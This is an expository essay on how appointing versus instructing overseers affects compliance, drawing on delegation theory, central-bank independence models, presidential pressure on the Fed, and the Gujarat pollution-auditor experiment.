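# Appointing Overseers or Instructing Them: What Changes Compliance

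## Choosing, instructing and removing an overseer

An overseer examines one party's conduct or work on behalf of another, then reports or decides on what it finds. It may be a person, an organisation or an AI model, such as a judge, a factory inspector, a company's auditor or a language model that grades other models' answers. Anyone who wants to influence an overseer can choose who holds the post, tell the holder what to do, or threaten to remove the holder. Governments and firms tend to do several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of them had an effect.

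Most of the theory comes from economists and political scientists who study delegation. In the standard set-up, which Magazinnik (2020) lays out for students in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a principal hands a task to an agent, as a manager does to an employee or Congress to a government agency. Watching the agent perfectly is impossible or too expensive, so the agent may act badly without anyone noticing. Economists call this moral hazard. Hiring an overseer is a common remedy, but the overseer is also an agent with its own interests, so *Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) takes up the old question of who will oversee the overseer.

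### Complying with whom?

Oversight involves more parties than plain delegation does. The principal is the party the overseer is supposed to act for. The overseen party is the person, firm or AI system under scrutiny. The appointer chooses the overseer and may be the principal, the overseen party or neither. The mandate is the written task and standard that the overseer is supposed to apply, and it may be written by yet another party.

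Suppose a family firm wants a bank loan, and the bank asks for audited accounts. The firm picks an auditor and pays her fee. The bank is the principal, since the audit exists for its benefit. The firm is both the overseen party and the appointer, and the mandate is a set of accounting standards that a professional body wrote long before. The auditor finds that the firm has booked some of next year's sales early. She mentions it to the owner, who is unhappy, and she signs the accounts anyway. She has complied with the owner but not with the bank. Whether she has complied with the professional body depends on how much room its standards leave for judgement about when a sale counts.

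An overseer complies when it does what a particular party wants, so we can't say whether an auditor complies without naming the party. The public can be in the same position as the bank. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution, and the people who breathed the air had no say. People who call oversight "independent" often don't specify whom it is independent of, and an inspector with no ties to the factories may still depend entirely on a minister.

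### How appointment works, and how instruction works

The firm may have turned down two stricter auditors before it found this one, who would have signed the same accounts for anybody. This is a selection effect, in which the accounts were approved because a different overseer holds the post. Or she may be strict by temperament but want next year's fee. This is a retention incentive, in which the same person behaves differently because reappointment, future work or dismissal is at stake. She may also be retiring in June, when the firm can do nothing more for her, and still find it awkward to act against the people who gave her the job. This is an obligation effect, in which an overseer favours the party that chose it even with nothing further to gain.

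These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A single fixed term, with no reappointment and no later work for the firm, removes the retention incentive but does not affect selection or obligation. Assigning auditors to firms by lottery prevents a firm from choosing a lenient auditor and leaves the auditor with no appointment to be grateful for, but she may still fear dismissal if the firm can dismiss her. The power to remove an overseer need not belong to whoever appointed her. In some American states, for example, voters can remove judges chosen by a governor.

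Landa and Le Bihan work out when the prospect of keeping a post is enough to make an agent work hard. In their simple case, the principal can only keep or fire the agent and sees only whether things went well. Let W be the post's worth to the agent, k the cost of effort, and ω the amount by which effort raises the chance of success. The agent works hard if W is at least k/ω. With k at 0.3 and ω at 0.5, the post has to be worth 0.6 or more. If effort raises the chance of success by only half as much, so that ω is 0.25, the post has to be worth 1.2 or more. Much oversight probably resembles the second case, since a missed violation may come to light years later or never.

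Landa and Le Bihan also add overseers who can pay to find out what the agent did and who then keep or fire him. If the overseers already know the result when they decide, none of them investigates. They keep the agent after a success and fire him after a failure, because their own jobs depend only on the visible result. The threat of removal makes an overseer attend to whatever the person with that power can observe, which may be very different from what the principal cares about. Gailmard (2023) describes a related effect among US political appointees, who rely on the president's support to keep their posts. To protect their reputation with the president, they may cede control to the bureaucracy they are there to manage.

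*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) shows that giving politicians stronger incentives to make an effort may leave voters less able to learn what kind of politician they have, and so less able to keep the good ones. Something similar is probably true of auditors. If every auditor behaves impeccably in the year before reappointment, whoever reappoints them can't use that year's conduct to tell good auditors from bad ones.

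A mandate changes what an overseer does mainly to the extent that somebody can check whether the overseer followed it. A clear text also helps an overseer who wants to do what its author wants but is unsure what that is, though finding such an overseer is a matter of selection. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A well-informed principal overrules a subordinate when they disagree, while a poorly informed one rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse. By the same reasoning, a principal who writes a mandate has formal authority over the overseer's whole workload but real authority only over the cases that someone can look into.

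### A small model of missed violations

A toy calculation makes the relation between the two levers visible. It is an illustration, and its numbers describe no actual inspectorate.

Let violations have a severity spread evenly from 0 to 100. The mandate requires the overseer to flag everything above 50. Left alone, the overseer would flag only what lies above a threshold of its own, t, and for a lenient overseer t is higher than 50. Someone can check a share q of the cases, and in those the mandate binds. In the rest the overseer follows its own threshold, so that everything between 50 and t goes unreported. As a share of all violations, the missed ones come to

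missed = (1 − q)(t − 50)/100

With t at 80 and q at 0.6, this is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. Only half of all violations lie above 50, so the overseer misses nearly a quarter of what it should flag. Either an overseer whose own threshold is closer to the mandate (t = 55) or a larger share of checkable cases (q = 0.9) would improve on this.

| Share of violations missed | 60% of cases checkable | 90% of cases checkable |
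|---|---|---|
| Lenient overseer (t = 80) | 12% | 3% |
| Overseer close to the mandate (t = 55) | 2% | 0.5% |

Here the better appointee beats better checking by one percentage point, but other numbers would reverse that. The more durable lesson is that the two effects multiply, so appointment matters most where nobody can check the instructions, and checking matters most when the overseer is a poor one. When 60% of cases are checkable, the better appointee saves ten percentage points; at 90% the same change of person saves two and a half, and at 100% it would save nothing. Better checking saves nine points with the lenient overseer and one and a half with the other.

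All this assumes that the appointer wants violations flagged. An appointer who wants them left unflagged will use the same formula to pick a high t. With t at 100, the overseer flags nothing that it can avoid flagging. When 60% of cases are checkable, 20% of all violations then go unflagged, and these are all the serious ones that nobody can check. A hostile appointer can therefore do the most harm in the same posts where a friendly one can do the most good. An overseen party that chooses its own overseer may be a hostile appointer, even if it would never describe itself that way.

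Each of the appointment channels acts on the threshold t. Selection brings in someone with a different threshold. A retention incentive shifts the threshold that the same overseer applies toward what the holder of the removal power wants, while a sense of obligation shifts it toward what the appointer wants.

Some of the model's simplifications matter. It assumes that the overseer knows which cases somebody will check. If checks were random and the penalty heavy, the overseer would have to treat every case as if it would be checked, and even a modest q could do much to secure compliance. The model also treats each case as either wholly checkable or not checkable at all. In a preliminary draft on the resolution of claims, Kornhauser (2019) instead models each claim as two facts, only one of which the principal can observe. The agent may disagree with the principal about how much weight each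 fact deserves, or about how many claims should succeed overall. Kornhauser finds that if some disagreement is inevitable, the principal does better with an agent who has a bit of both biases, because the two can then disagree mostly about claims where the agent's information is worth least.

The larger omission is effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model the principal learns the facts with probability E and then takes her favourite option, worth B to her. Otherwise she depends on the agent. He learns the facts with probability e, and if he does, his own favourite goes through, which is worth αB to her on average. Before the cost of her own inquiries, she can expect

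EB + (1 − E)eαB

The number α measures how well the agent's wishes fit the principal's. It counts only with weight 1 − E, much as t counts only with weight 1 − q, so the lesson about appointment also holds in this quite different model. Aghion and Tirole treat α as given, but a footnote mentions ways to raise it: recruitment and training, the design of careers, and enforced rules on what subordinates may do. This is close to a list of selection, retention and instruction. The agent's effort, e, however, is not given. It benefits him only when the principal is uninformed, so the more she finds out for herself, the less he tries to find out. An overseer whose every finding somebody re-examines may stop looking very hard. Better checking can only help in the threshold model, but here it also discourages the work the principal wanted an overseer for.

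### The ally principle and its exceptions

The obvious choice for a principal is to appoint the agent whose views are closest to her own, a rule known in the delegation literature as the ally principle. In the threshold model, a principal who is content with the mandate looks for an overseer with t at 50.

*Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) examined which results of the standard models depend on which assumptions. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo, 2010) summarizes this and other work as showing that the ally principle holds when the candidates are fully informed and differ only in their views. It can fail when some candidates are more able than others, or when they are not fully informed.

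Ability is the exception that matters most in everyday appointments. Among the cases that nobody can check, an ally with t at 50 who notices only half of what is in front of him misses 25% of all violations, while a sharp-eyed overseer with t at 60 misses 10%. The principal should choose the sharp-eyed overseer, although she agrees with him less. *Competence versus control*, a paper on governing through intermediaries, describes a standing dilemma in which competent intermediaries are hard to control because they can bring benefits and cause trouble, while tight control limits their competence.

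Jo's own objection is that a principal seldom appoints a lone overseer. She usually appoints the head of an agency whose staff she did not choose and cannot easily dismiss. In Jo's model, a subordinate makes the initial decision, and the boss can change it only with some effort. On the threshold scale, suppose the principal wants 50, the staff want 80, and the head will not bother to overrule them for a gap of 10 points or less. If the principal appoints a perfect ally at 50, the staff settle on 60, the highest threshold the head will leave in place. If she appoints a head at 40, the staff settle on the 50 she wanted, so the best head is stricter than she is. In other cases, the choice of head makes no difference. If the staff want 55, they get it under a head at 48 or at 60. Jo and Rothenberg (2014) later developed the same objection in a published model in *The Importance of Bureaucratic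 Hierarchy*.

An appointee who has to bargain with outsiders gives a further reason to avoid allies. Bertelli and Feldmann studied this in 2007 for presidential appointments. As Sorge (2014), in *Lobbying (Strategically Appointed) Bureaucrats*, summarises their result, a president facing an organised interest group does better with an appointee of extreme views, who offsets the group's pull. Sorge's own version has a simple formula. The outcome is a weighted average of what the appointee wants and what the group wants, with weight β on the group. An appointer who wants the outcome to land on x, when the group wants y, must choose someone whose own position is

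(x − βy)/(1 − β)

Suppose the appointer wants a threshold of 50, the industry wants 80, and the industry has a weight of one third, meaning that bargaining moves the threshold a third of the way from the overseer's preference to the industry's. An ally who also wants 50 would be bargained up to 60. To get 50, the appointer needs an overseer who wants 35. The more weight the industry has, the more extreme the overseer must be. At a weight of one half, the appointer needs one who wants 20.

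In this setting Sorge calls selection "a perfect substitute" for control by statute, so a good enough choice of person would make the mandate redundant. This depends on demanding conditions: a single body makes the appointment, that body and the legislature want the same thing, and everyone knows everyone's preferences, including the candidates'. If the appointer and the legislature differ, the legislature tightens the mandate. It sets a reference policy and allows the agency to depart from it by at most r − c, where r is the largest possible shock and c is the distance between legislature and appointer. Once c reaches r, the agency has no discretion left. If the legislature must confirm the appointee, lobbying can regain its influence, because the group's expected pressure affects whom the legislature will accept.

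Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, find a more technical exception when the world can be in only a finite number of states and the agent's bias is moderate. A slightly closer ally is then not necessarily better, and the principal prefers an amateur.

Researchers cannot easily tell whether real principals follow the ally principle, because they lack a proper measure of an agency's preferences. As Jo explains, most studies instead test whether legislatures delegate more under unified government, on the assumption that a unified government is better at finding allies. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress after the Second World War delegated less when government was divided. Volden, studying welfare programmes in the American states from 1935 to 1996, found no such link. Even a clear result would show only how principals choose, and finding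 out what appointees do in office requires a different kind of study.

### The experiment one would want

The ideal study independently varies who chooses the overseer and how precise the instructions are. In half of the cases an interested party, such as the overseen firm, chooses the overseer, and in the other half a lottery assigns one. Half of the overseers in each group receive a precise mandate, and the others receive only a general request to check. Pay and the share of cases re-examined are the same in all four groups. A separate team then reviews a sample of cases without knowing which group they came from, so that the experimenters can count what the overseers missed.

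The threshold model can illustrate the possible results. Suppose the lottery produces overseers with t at 65, firms would pick overseers with t at 80, and someone re-examines 60% of cases throughout. Without a mandate, re-examination has no standard to enforce, so the overseer follows its own threshold in every case. These assumptions give the following invented results.

| Share of violations missed | No mandate | Mandate |
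|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses | 30% | 12% |
| Lottery assigns | 15% | 6% |

The mandate lowers the rate by 18 percentage points when the firm chooses the overseer and by 9 when a lottery does. The lottery lowers it by 15 points without a mandate and by 6 with one. The effect of each therefore depends on whether the other is present. A study that compared only overseers chosen by firms without a mandate and overseers chosen by lottery with one would find a fall from 30% to 6%, but could not show how much each change contributed. If pay also rose, the effects would be even harder to separate.

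The full design still does not separate the appointment channels from one another. To remove the retention incentive, the experimenters can guarantee that firm and overseer will never deal with each other again. To isolate obligation, they can have the same overseers handle some cases for firms that chose them and some for firms assigned to them by lottery. If an overseer is softer on the firms that chose her, with no future business in view, selection cannot explain the difference, because the same person handled both kinds of case. To measure selection, they can compare different overseers on lottery cases and test whether those whom firms like to choose are more lenient than those they pass over.

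The experimenters would also have to score each decision separately against what the appointer wanted, what the principal wanted and what the mandate required. When a mandate is badly drafted, what it requires differs from what the principal wanted, so an overseer may look disobedient for doing what the principal hoped for.

Regulators rarely have a reason to run an experiment like this. When they take the choice of auditor away from the client, they may well raise the fee and add checks at the same time, because they want the reform to work and aren't particularly interested in which part made it work. A laboratory experiment can hold pay and checking fixed, but the stakes are small and the overseers hold the job for only an hour. The four groups are easiest to fill when the overseer is an AI model, since an experimenter can rerun the same cases with a different model or prompt.

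## Central bankers: a conservative appointee or a contract

A central banker sets interest rates and, through them, controls inflation with some delay. She is an unusual overseer because she mostly restrains the government that appointed her. The principal is the public, which wants stable prices. The government may write her mandate, but it also has a reason to want the mandate broken. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists worked out two ways for a government to guard against this temptation. It can appoint someone whose views differ from its own, or it can appoint someone who shares its views and penalize her for inflation. Both fit into the same small model, so they are easy to compare numerically.

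### The inflation bias

Workers and firms agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. Output rises above its natural level, which is its level when inflation matches expectations. A government facing an election would like that to happen, but wage setters know this, so they expect higher inflation and ask for higher wages. The government ends up with higher inflation and no extra output. Economists call this excess inflation the inflation bias. As Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) recount in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Barro and Gordon set out the argument formally in 1983.

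Let π be inflation, πe the inflation that wage setters expect, and ε a shock to supply, positive for a good harvest and negative for a jump in the oil price. Output, measured from its natural level, is π − πe + ε. The government would like output to be k above natural and inflation to be zero. Its loss from missing these aims is

½[λ(π − πe + ε − k)² + π²]

where λ is the weight it puts on output compared with inflation. Wage setters move before the shock arrives, and the government picks inflation after seeing it. With πe already fixed, the loss is smallest where its derivative is zero:

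λ(π − πe + ε − k) + π = 0, so π = λ(πe + k − ε)/(1 + λ)

Wage setters can do this calculation too. The shock is zero on average, so they expect πe = λ(πe + k)/(1 + λ), which gives πe = λk. Putting that back into the government's choice gives

π = λk − λε/(1 + λ)

The bias is λk whatever the shock, and it does not raise output because everyone expected it. The rest of the formula describes how policy partly offsets shocks, which is useful to the public. Output is ε/(1 + λ), so it moves less than the shock does.

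If λ = 0.5, k = 4 and ε = 3, with inflation and output in percentage points, the bias is 2 and the response to the shock is −1. Inflation is therefore 1, and output is 2 above its natural level instead of 3. After a shock of −3, the government lets inflation rise to 3, and output falls 2 below its natural level instead of 3. The ideal arrangement would keep this cushioning of output and remove the bias.

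### A banker who minds inflation more

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who does not share society's aims and puts "too large" a weight on keeping inflation stable. In the equations, this banker has a smaller λ than society does. This is an exception to the ally principle, because the government does better with a banker it disagrees with.

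An appointee with λ = 0.25 halves the bias to 1. But because she cares less about output, her response to the shock weakens from −1 to −0.6, and output rises by 2.4 instead of 2. Any choice of λ that reduces the bias also weakens the response to the shock.

Rogoff shows that the ideal appointee places "a large, but finite, weight" on inflation. A banker who cares only about inflation, with λ at zero, removes the bias but does nothing to cushion output against shocks. Starting from the government's own λ, a slightly more conservative banker cushions output almost as well, because the government's response to shocks was already the best one and small departures from a best choice hardly matter. The bias meanwhile falls in proportion to λ. Near zero, the same reasoning favors a little more concern for output, which adds almost no harm from inflation. If shocks of 3 and −3 are equally likely,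 the best appointee in this example has a λ of about 0.14.

### A penalty on inflation

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, left the banker's preferences alone and changed her rewards. Suppose she has the government's own λ but also loses λk for every point of inflation, through her pay or in some other way that matters to her. Her best choice now satisfies

λ(π − πe + ε − k) + π + λk = 0

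The penalty cancels the term in k, the source of the temptation. Wage setters then expect zero inflation, and the banker sets π = −λε/(1 + λ). In the example, the penalty is 2 per point, average inflation is zero, and the response to the shock is still −1.

The table compares the arrangements, with the average loss calculated from the government's own λ of 0.5 and shocks of 3 or −3.

| Arrangement | Average inflation | Response of inflation to a shock of 3 | Average loss |
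|---|---|---|---|
| Government decides (λ = 0.5) | 2 | −1 | 7.50 |
| Conservative appointee (λ = 0.25) | 1 | −0.6 | 6.12 |
| Best conservative appointee (λ ≈ 0.14) | 0.56 | −0.37 | 5.96 |
| Appointee who cares only about inflation (λ = 0) | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |
| Contract (λ = 0.5, penalty of 2 per point) | 0 | −1 | 5.50 |

Larger shocks make the choice of person riskier. If the shocks are 6 or −6, the appointee who cares only about inflation produces an average loss of 13, compared with 12 if the government decides for itself and 10 under the contract.

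Walsh found that the contract works even when the central bank knows things about the economy that the government does not. The penalty depends only on actual inflation, which anyone can look up, so nobody has to verify what the bank knew. Few overseers have a mandate that is so easy to check; no monthly statistic shows the violations an auditor missed, for example.

The choice of person still matters under the contract, because her λ determines how she responds to shocks. The penalty also has to suit her λ. If the government gave the same penalty of 2 per point to the appointee with λ = 0.25, average inflation would be −1, and prices would fall year after year.

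### Targets and terms of office

Governments give central bankers inflation targets, but do not usually tie their pay to inflation. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Svensson (1997) showed that a target can have the same effect as a contract if the government sets it below the rate it wants by exactly the amount of the bias. In the example, the target is −2. A banker who dislikes missing it bears a loss of ½(π + 2)² instead of ½π². This expands to ½π² + 2π plus a constant, which includes Walsh's penalty of 2 per point. If the best inflation rate for society were 3% and the bias 2, the government would set a target of 1% and get 3%. Svensson's target also works better than Rogoff's appointee because it does not reduce the cushioning of shocks, and he considers targets easier to put into practice than contracts.

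This instruction is odd, though, because a banker who did exactly what the public needed would overshoot her written target by two points in an average year. A committee reviewing her record against that target would conclude that she had failed. If it then punished her for the overshoot, her incentives would no longer match those in the model.

The equivalence between targets and contracts weakens when the government is unsure of the central banker's preferences. Beetsma and Jensen, in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, found that the best contract then does strictly better than the best target, and that a combination of the two does better still. A target's effect depends on how much the banker minds missing it, which the government doesn't know, but the government can set the size of a contract's penalty itself.

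Appointing a conservative can also be useful when contracts and targets are both available. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, assumed that wage setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign, so the bias varies. If they learn in advance of a shock of −2, the bias in the running example rises from 2 to 3, and a fixed penalty of 2 leaves a bias of 1. If the banker instead has λ = 0.25 and a matching penalty of 1, the remaining bias is only 0.5. A smaller λ shrinks the bias whatever its size, which helps if nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance.

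Waller and Walsh (1996), in *Central-Bank Independence, Economic Behavior, and Optimal Term Lengths*, asked how long a central banker's term should be. Long terms make elections less disruptive because a new government does not immediately appoint a new banker. But the public's preferences may change permanently, and a very long term keeps in office a banker chosen for the old ones. They found that the best term is longer for a conservative banker. *Comment*, a reply to Waller and Walsh, objects that a government would choose the banker's conservatism and term length together. Under a contract or a target, the best degree of conservatism then no longer depends on the term.

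Making dismissal possible but difficult is another way to combine firmness with flexibility. In ordinary times the conservative banker can ignore the government, because removing her isn't worth the trouble. When an extreme shock makes removal worthwhile, she gives way just enough to keep her job. Her wish to stay in office then serves the public, provided that the government threatens dismissal only in emergencies.

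### Who enforces the contract?

The government would impose Walsh's penalty, but it also wanted the extra output in the first place. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence*, therefore argued that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the temptation.

In the running example, suppose no shock occurs and wage setters trust the contract, so they expect zero inflation. If the government enforces the penalty, inflation and output both stay at zero and the loss is 4. If it waives the penalty once wages are fixed, the banker sets inflation at 1.33, output rises by the same amount, and the loss falls to 2.67. If wage setters expect the waiver, inflation returns to 2 with no gain in output and the loss is 6. The government is therefore tempted to promise enforcement and then waive the penalty, and the contract is worthless if people realise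 this.

The same objection applies to Rogoff's appointee. Once wage setters expect her inflation rate of 1, the government would prefer 1.67, so it has a motive to replace her. But replacing a governor in mid-term is a public act that may provoke a fight, while a minister can waive a penalty by doing nothing. An appointment is therefore probably harder to undo than a contract. How much harder depends on the law on removing governors, and in the United States the president's power to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor is in dispute.

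Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put the objection into a model in which the government can revise its delegation. If revising costs nothing, delegating does nothing for credibility. If revising is costly, the bias gets smaller but never quite goes away. A version for the running example, invented here only to show the mechanism, lets the government change the penalty after wages are fixed at a cost of ½c times the square of the change. The bias that remains is

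λk/(1 + c(1 + λ)²)

With c at zero this is the full 2, and with c at 1 it is about 0.6. The government announces a penalty of 2.3, but everyone knows it will later cut this to 1.4 and sets their expectations accordingly. Jensen also finds that these costs improve the bad outcomes but make the best policy harder to sustain, probably because a government keeps its word partly for fear of what happens after it loses everyone's trust, and the costs make those consequences less severe.

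Much therefore depends on how easily real governments can go back on a delegation. Giordani and Spagnolo, in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply to McCallum that political institutions can slow renegotiation, reduce what a government gains from it, or prevent it altogether. A law that two chambers must agree to amend is harder to waive than a minister's letter. This is a good answer for a country with many veto points, unless a single party controls them all.

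McCallum's other objection is that a central bank can resist the temptation behind the bias even if nothing forces it to. The bias and the response to shocks are separate terms in the formula, so a banker who understands this can leave out the bias term, λk, and still respond to shocks. She would need neither unusual preferences nor a penalty, but she would have to care more about the long run than about this year's output, and finding such a person is again a matter of selection.

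Both remedies also assume that inflation tends to be too high. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, a 2024 working paper from the Swedish central bank, reconsiders them for the case where interest rates cannot fall far below zero and expected inflation can also be too low. When it is too low, a penalty that always pushes inflation down could worsen the problem.

### New Zealand's written target

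New Zealand came closest to trying Walsh's idea. Its 1989 arrangement gave the governor a written inflation target, backed by the possibility of dismissal. *Inflation Targeting*, a 1993 article on New Zealand and Canada, explains how economists came to see such an announced target as a contract between government and central bank, with dismissal as one possible penalty. In *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, Walsh (1995) judged that New Zealand's system most resembled a performance contract, while European reforms focused on political independence and paid less attention to the banker's incentives. He noted that the New Zealand system had not really been tested.

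Dismissal is a cruder penalty than the one in Walsh's model, which grows with each extra point of inflation. A governor who fears dismissal faces no penalty until she misses the target, at which point she may lose her job. New Zealand also adopted the target, the accountability procedures and the threat of dismissal together, so it is impossible to tell from its record alone which of them was responsible for what followed.

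### What governments do after they tie their own hands

Many countries have since given their central banks more legal independence. If governments were sincere, one would expect them to appoint fewer political allies as governors. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested this in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, using 317 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They scored each appointment on whether the governor had ties to the executive, whether the international press saw a political motive, and whether academic experts from the country considered the governor independent when appointed. Of the 587 economists they contacted, 262 replied.

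Where central banks had gained control over monetary policy, reforms meant to protect governors from politics went together with more political appointments. The pattern was weaker in countries trying to join the European Union or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund, where outsiders were watching. Ioannidou and colleagues describe this as a seesaw, in which politicians who lose one instrument turn to another. This suggests that a government can comply with the letter of a reform while using its choice of governor to regain some of the control it gave up in law.

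Political appointments were also associated with worse results. Inflation was 0.46 percentage points lower under governors who scored one standard deviation higher on independence, a little more than one extra favourable answer out of three. Ioannidou and colleagues do not claim that the appointments caused this, since governments may turn to allies when inflation and debt are already a problem. The expert scores are also open to hindsight. Respondents were surveyed in 2020 about how independent a governor had seemed on appointment, up to 35 years earlier, and they knew how things had turned out. Market prices are less affected by hindsight, and they show a small effect in the same direction. Over an 11-day window around the announcement, an appointee who was more independent by a similar margin raised the return on government bonds by 0.12%.

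### Careers as a guide to policy

An appointer who wants a central banker with a low λ cannot observe it directly. Adolph, a political scientist, uses careers as a proxy. His conference paper *Paper Autonomy, Private Ambition* (2003) draws on the careers of central bankers in twenty rich democracies over half a century. In *The Missing Politics of Central Banks*, which sums up his later work, he reports that boards full of former private financiers deliver lower inflation, while boards full of people from other public agencies tend to produce higher inflation. In countries with weak labour movements, such as the United States and Britain, the financiers also bring higher unemployment. A government that appoints a commercial banker may therefore be getting something like Rogoff's conservative.

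Adolph gives two explanations. A career in finance may teach people to dislike inflation, in which case their later policy reflects a selection effect. But central bankers also go on to well-paid jobs in finance or high posts in government, and they may set policy to please those future employers, whom Adolph calls "shadow principals". This works somewhat like a retention incentive, but the reward comes from somebody who neither appointed the banker nor can dismiss her. Adolph concludes in *Central banker careers and inflation in industrial democracies* (2013) that both explanations are probably at work. They are hard to separate because earlier work in a sector also strongly predicts where a central banker goes afterwards.

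Bolhuis and colleagues studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They used news reports to classify each transition as politically motivated or not, and compared how economies developed after the two kinds, allowing for earlier trends. After a political transition was announced, short-term interest rates fell, while inflation, expected inflation and economic growth rose. When the new governor also held unorthodox views on monetary policy, long-term inflation expectations rose by about one percentage point over two years relative to a comparison group. They did not move when a political appointee was orthodox, so the governor's views mattered as well as the politics of the appointment.

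These results do not isolate the effect of selection. A transition could count as political because the executive had forced out the previous governor. The successor may then have lowered interest rates because of her own views or because she feared being forced out too. Political transitions were also unevenly spread across countries. Most of the advanced economies had none, while in four emerging markets they made up at least three quarters of all transitions.

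### Nixon and Burns

Pressure on a banker already in office is harder to measure, because much of it happens in private. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials, 92% of them with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 of these meetings and calls, and Bill Clinton had 6.

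A president may call the chair because of a recession, so the number of contacts alone does not measure pressure. Drechsel relied on one episode in which the motive seems clear. In late 1971 Nixon wanted a strong economy for his re-election the following year, and he met Arthur Burns, the chair, 17 times in each of two successive quarters. Drechsel estimated a system of equations linking the number of contacts to interest rates, prices, output and government finances. He defined a pressure shock as one that raises contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices at first, and that explains most of the spike in contacts in late 1971.

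Drechsel estimates that ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point and left prices roughly 4% higher after several years. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over a decade. The method assumes that prices rise at first, so only the size and persistence of the rise are findings, and the margins of error are wide. Drechsel found no clear effect on output, which is what the inflation-bias model predicts once people see the pressure and expect it to work. Bolhuis and colleagues found faster growth after political transitions, at least in the short run. The two results may be compatible, since output can rise in the model while people are surprised, and Drechsel's output estimates are too imprecise to rule out such a gain.

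Nixon chose Burns, a fellow Republican and an old friend. At the swearing-in, Nixon joked that he hoped Burns would independently "conclude that my views are the ones that should be followed". Robert Hetzel, a historian of monetary policy, has argued that Burns didn't think monetary policy was the root of inflation and instead blamed factors such as trade union power. If so, Nixon may have got easy money by picking a man who believed in it, and the meetings may have added little.

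The votes of the Fed's policy committee are evidence that this is not the whole explanation. Before the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes were for tighter policy than Burns's committee adopted. After it, 12 of the 17 were for easier policy. Burns's beliefs about trade unions do not explain this reversal, although the economy had also changed, and rising inflation accounts for much of the later tightening. In his diary, Burns recorded Nixon's demands and his own assurances about the money supply, but he did not plainly admit that he changed policy to please Nixon.

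## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned pollution auditors to about half of 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, instead of letting those plants choose their own. They then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. They ran the experiment with the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which is the principal here because the auditors are supposed to inform it. The plants are the overseen parties, and under the old system they also appointed the auditors.

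### The old system

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme in 1996, after farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Every year, plants with a high potential for pollution had to submit an audit from a certified private firm, which they hired and paid themselves. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in waste water and chimney gas, and sent a standard report to the plant and the regulator. Every auditor had the same mandate, form and legal limits.

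On paper, the scheme had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm had to stop auditing a plant after three consecutive years. The regulator could disqualify an auditor who filed false reports.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit on average, and some people said one could be had for 10,000, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator's staff thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them, and industry went to court to have the scheme abolished because the regulator did nothing with the reports.

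### What the experiment changed

In 2009 the researchers randomly divided the plants, all around Ahmedabad and Surat, into two groups. The 240 plants in the comparison group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other 233, which had to accept them. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an honest audit and leave a small profit. Some people now propose paying the evaluators of AI companies from a central pool too.

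Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat. In the first year, auditors who did badly faced no specific consequences. From the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so that average pay stayed the same.

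The researchers also needed independent readings from plants under the old system to compare the two groups. Near the end of the second year, they sent the colleges to a sample of these plants without warning the auditors or passing the results to the regulator. They also measured emissions at 408 plants from both groups about six months after the last audit.

### Readings just below the limit

The law allowed 150 milligrams of suspended particles, mostly soot and dust, per cubic metre of chimney gas. In the comparison group, auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of this limit and 7% were above it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, 19% of the readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit.

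The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit and the colleges' readings did not, which points to false reporting. Bunching alone would not prove that anyone lied, because plants may spend just enough on filters to get under the limit, or a friendly regulator may have set it where most plants already were. But either would have made the colleges' readings bunch too. The auditors also reported too few very clean plants, which is odd if they were only trying to please their clients. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. If so, some of the false reports came from skimped work rather than collusion.

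Across all pollutants, 56% of the independent readings in the comparison group were within the limits, but the auditors reported about 85%. Roughly 29% of the auditors' readings were therefore false reports of compliance. This share was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower in the reform group. Some false reporting remained in that group. For suspended particles, 39% of its auditors' readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

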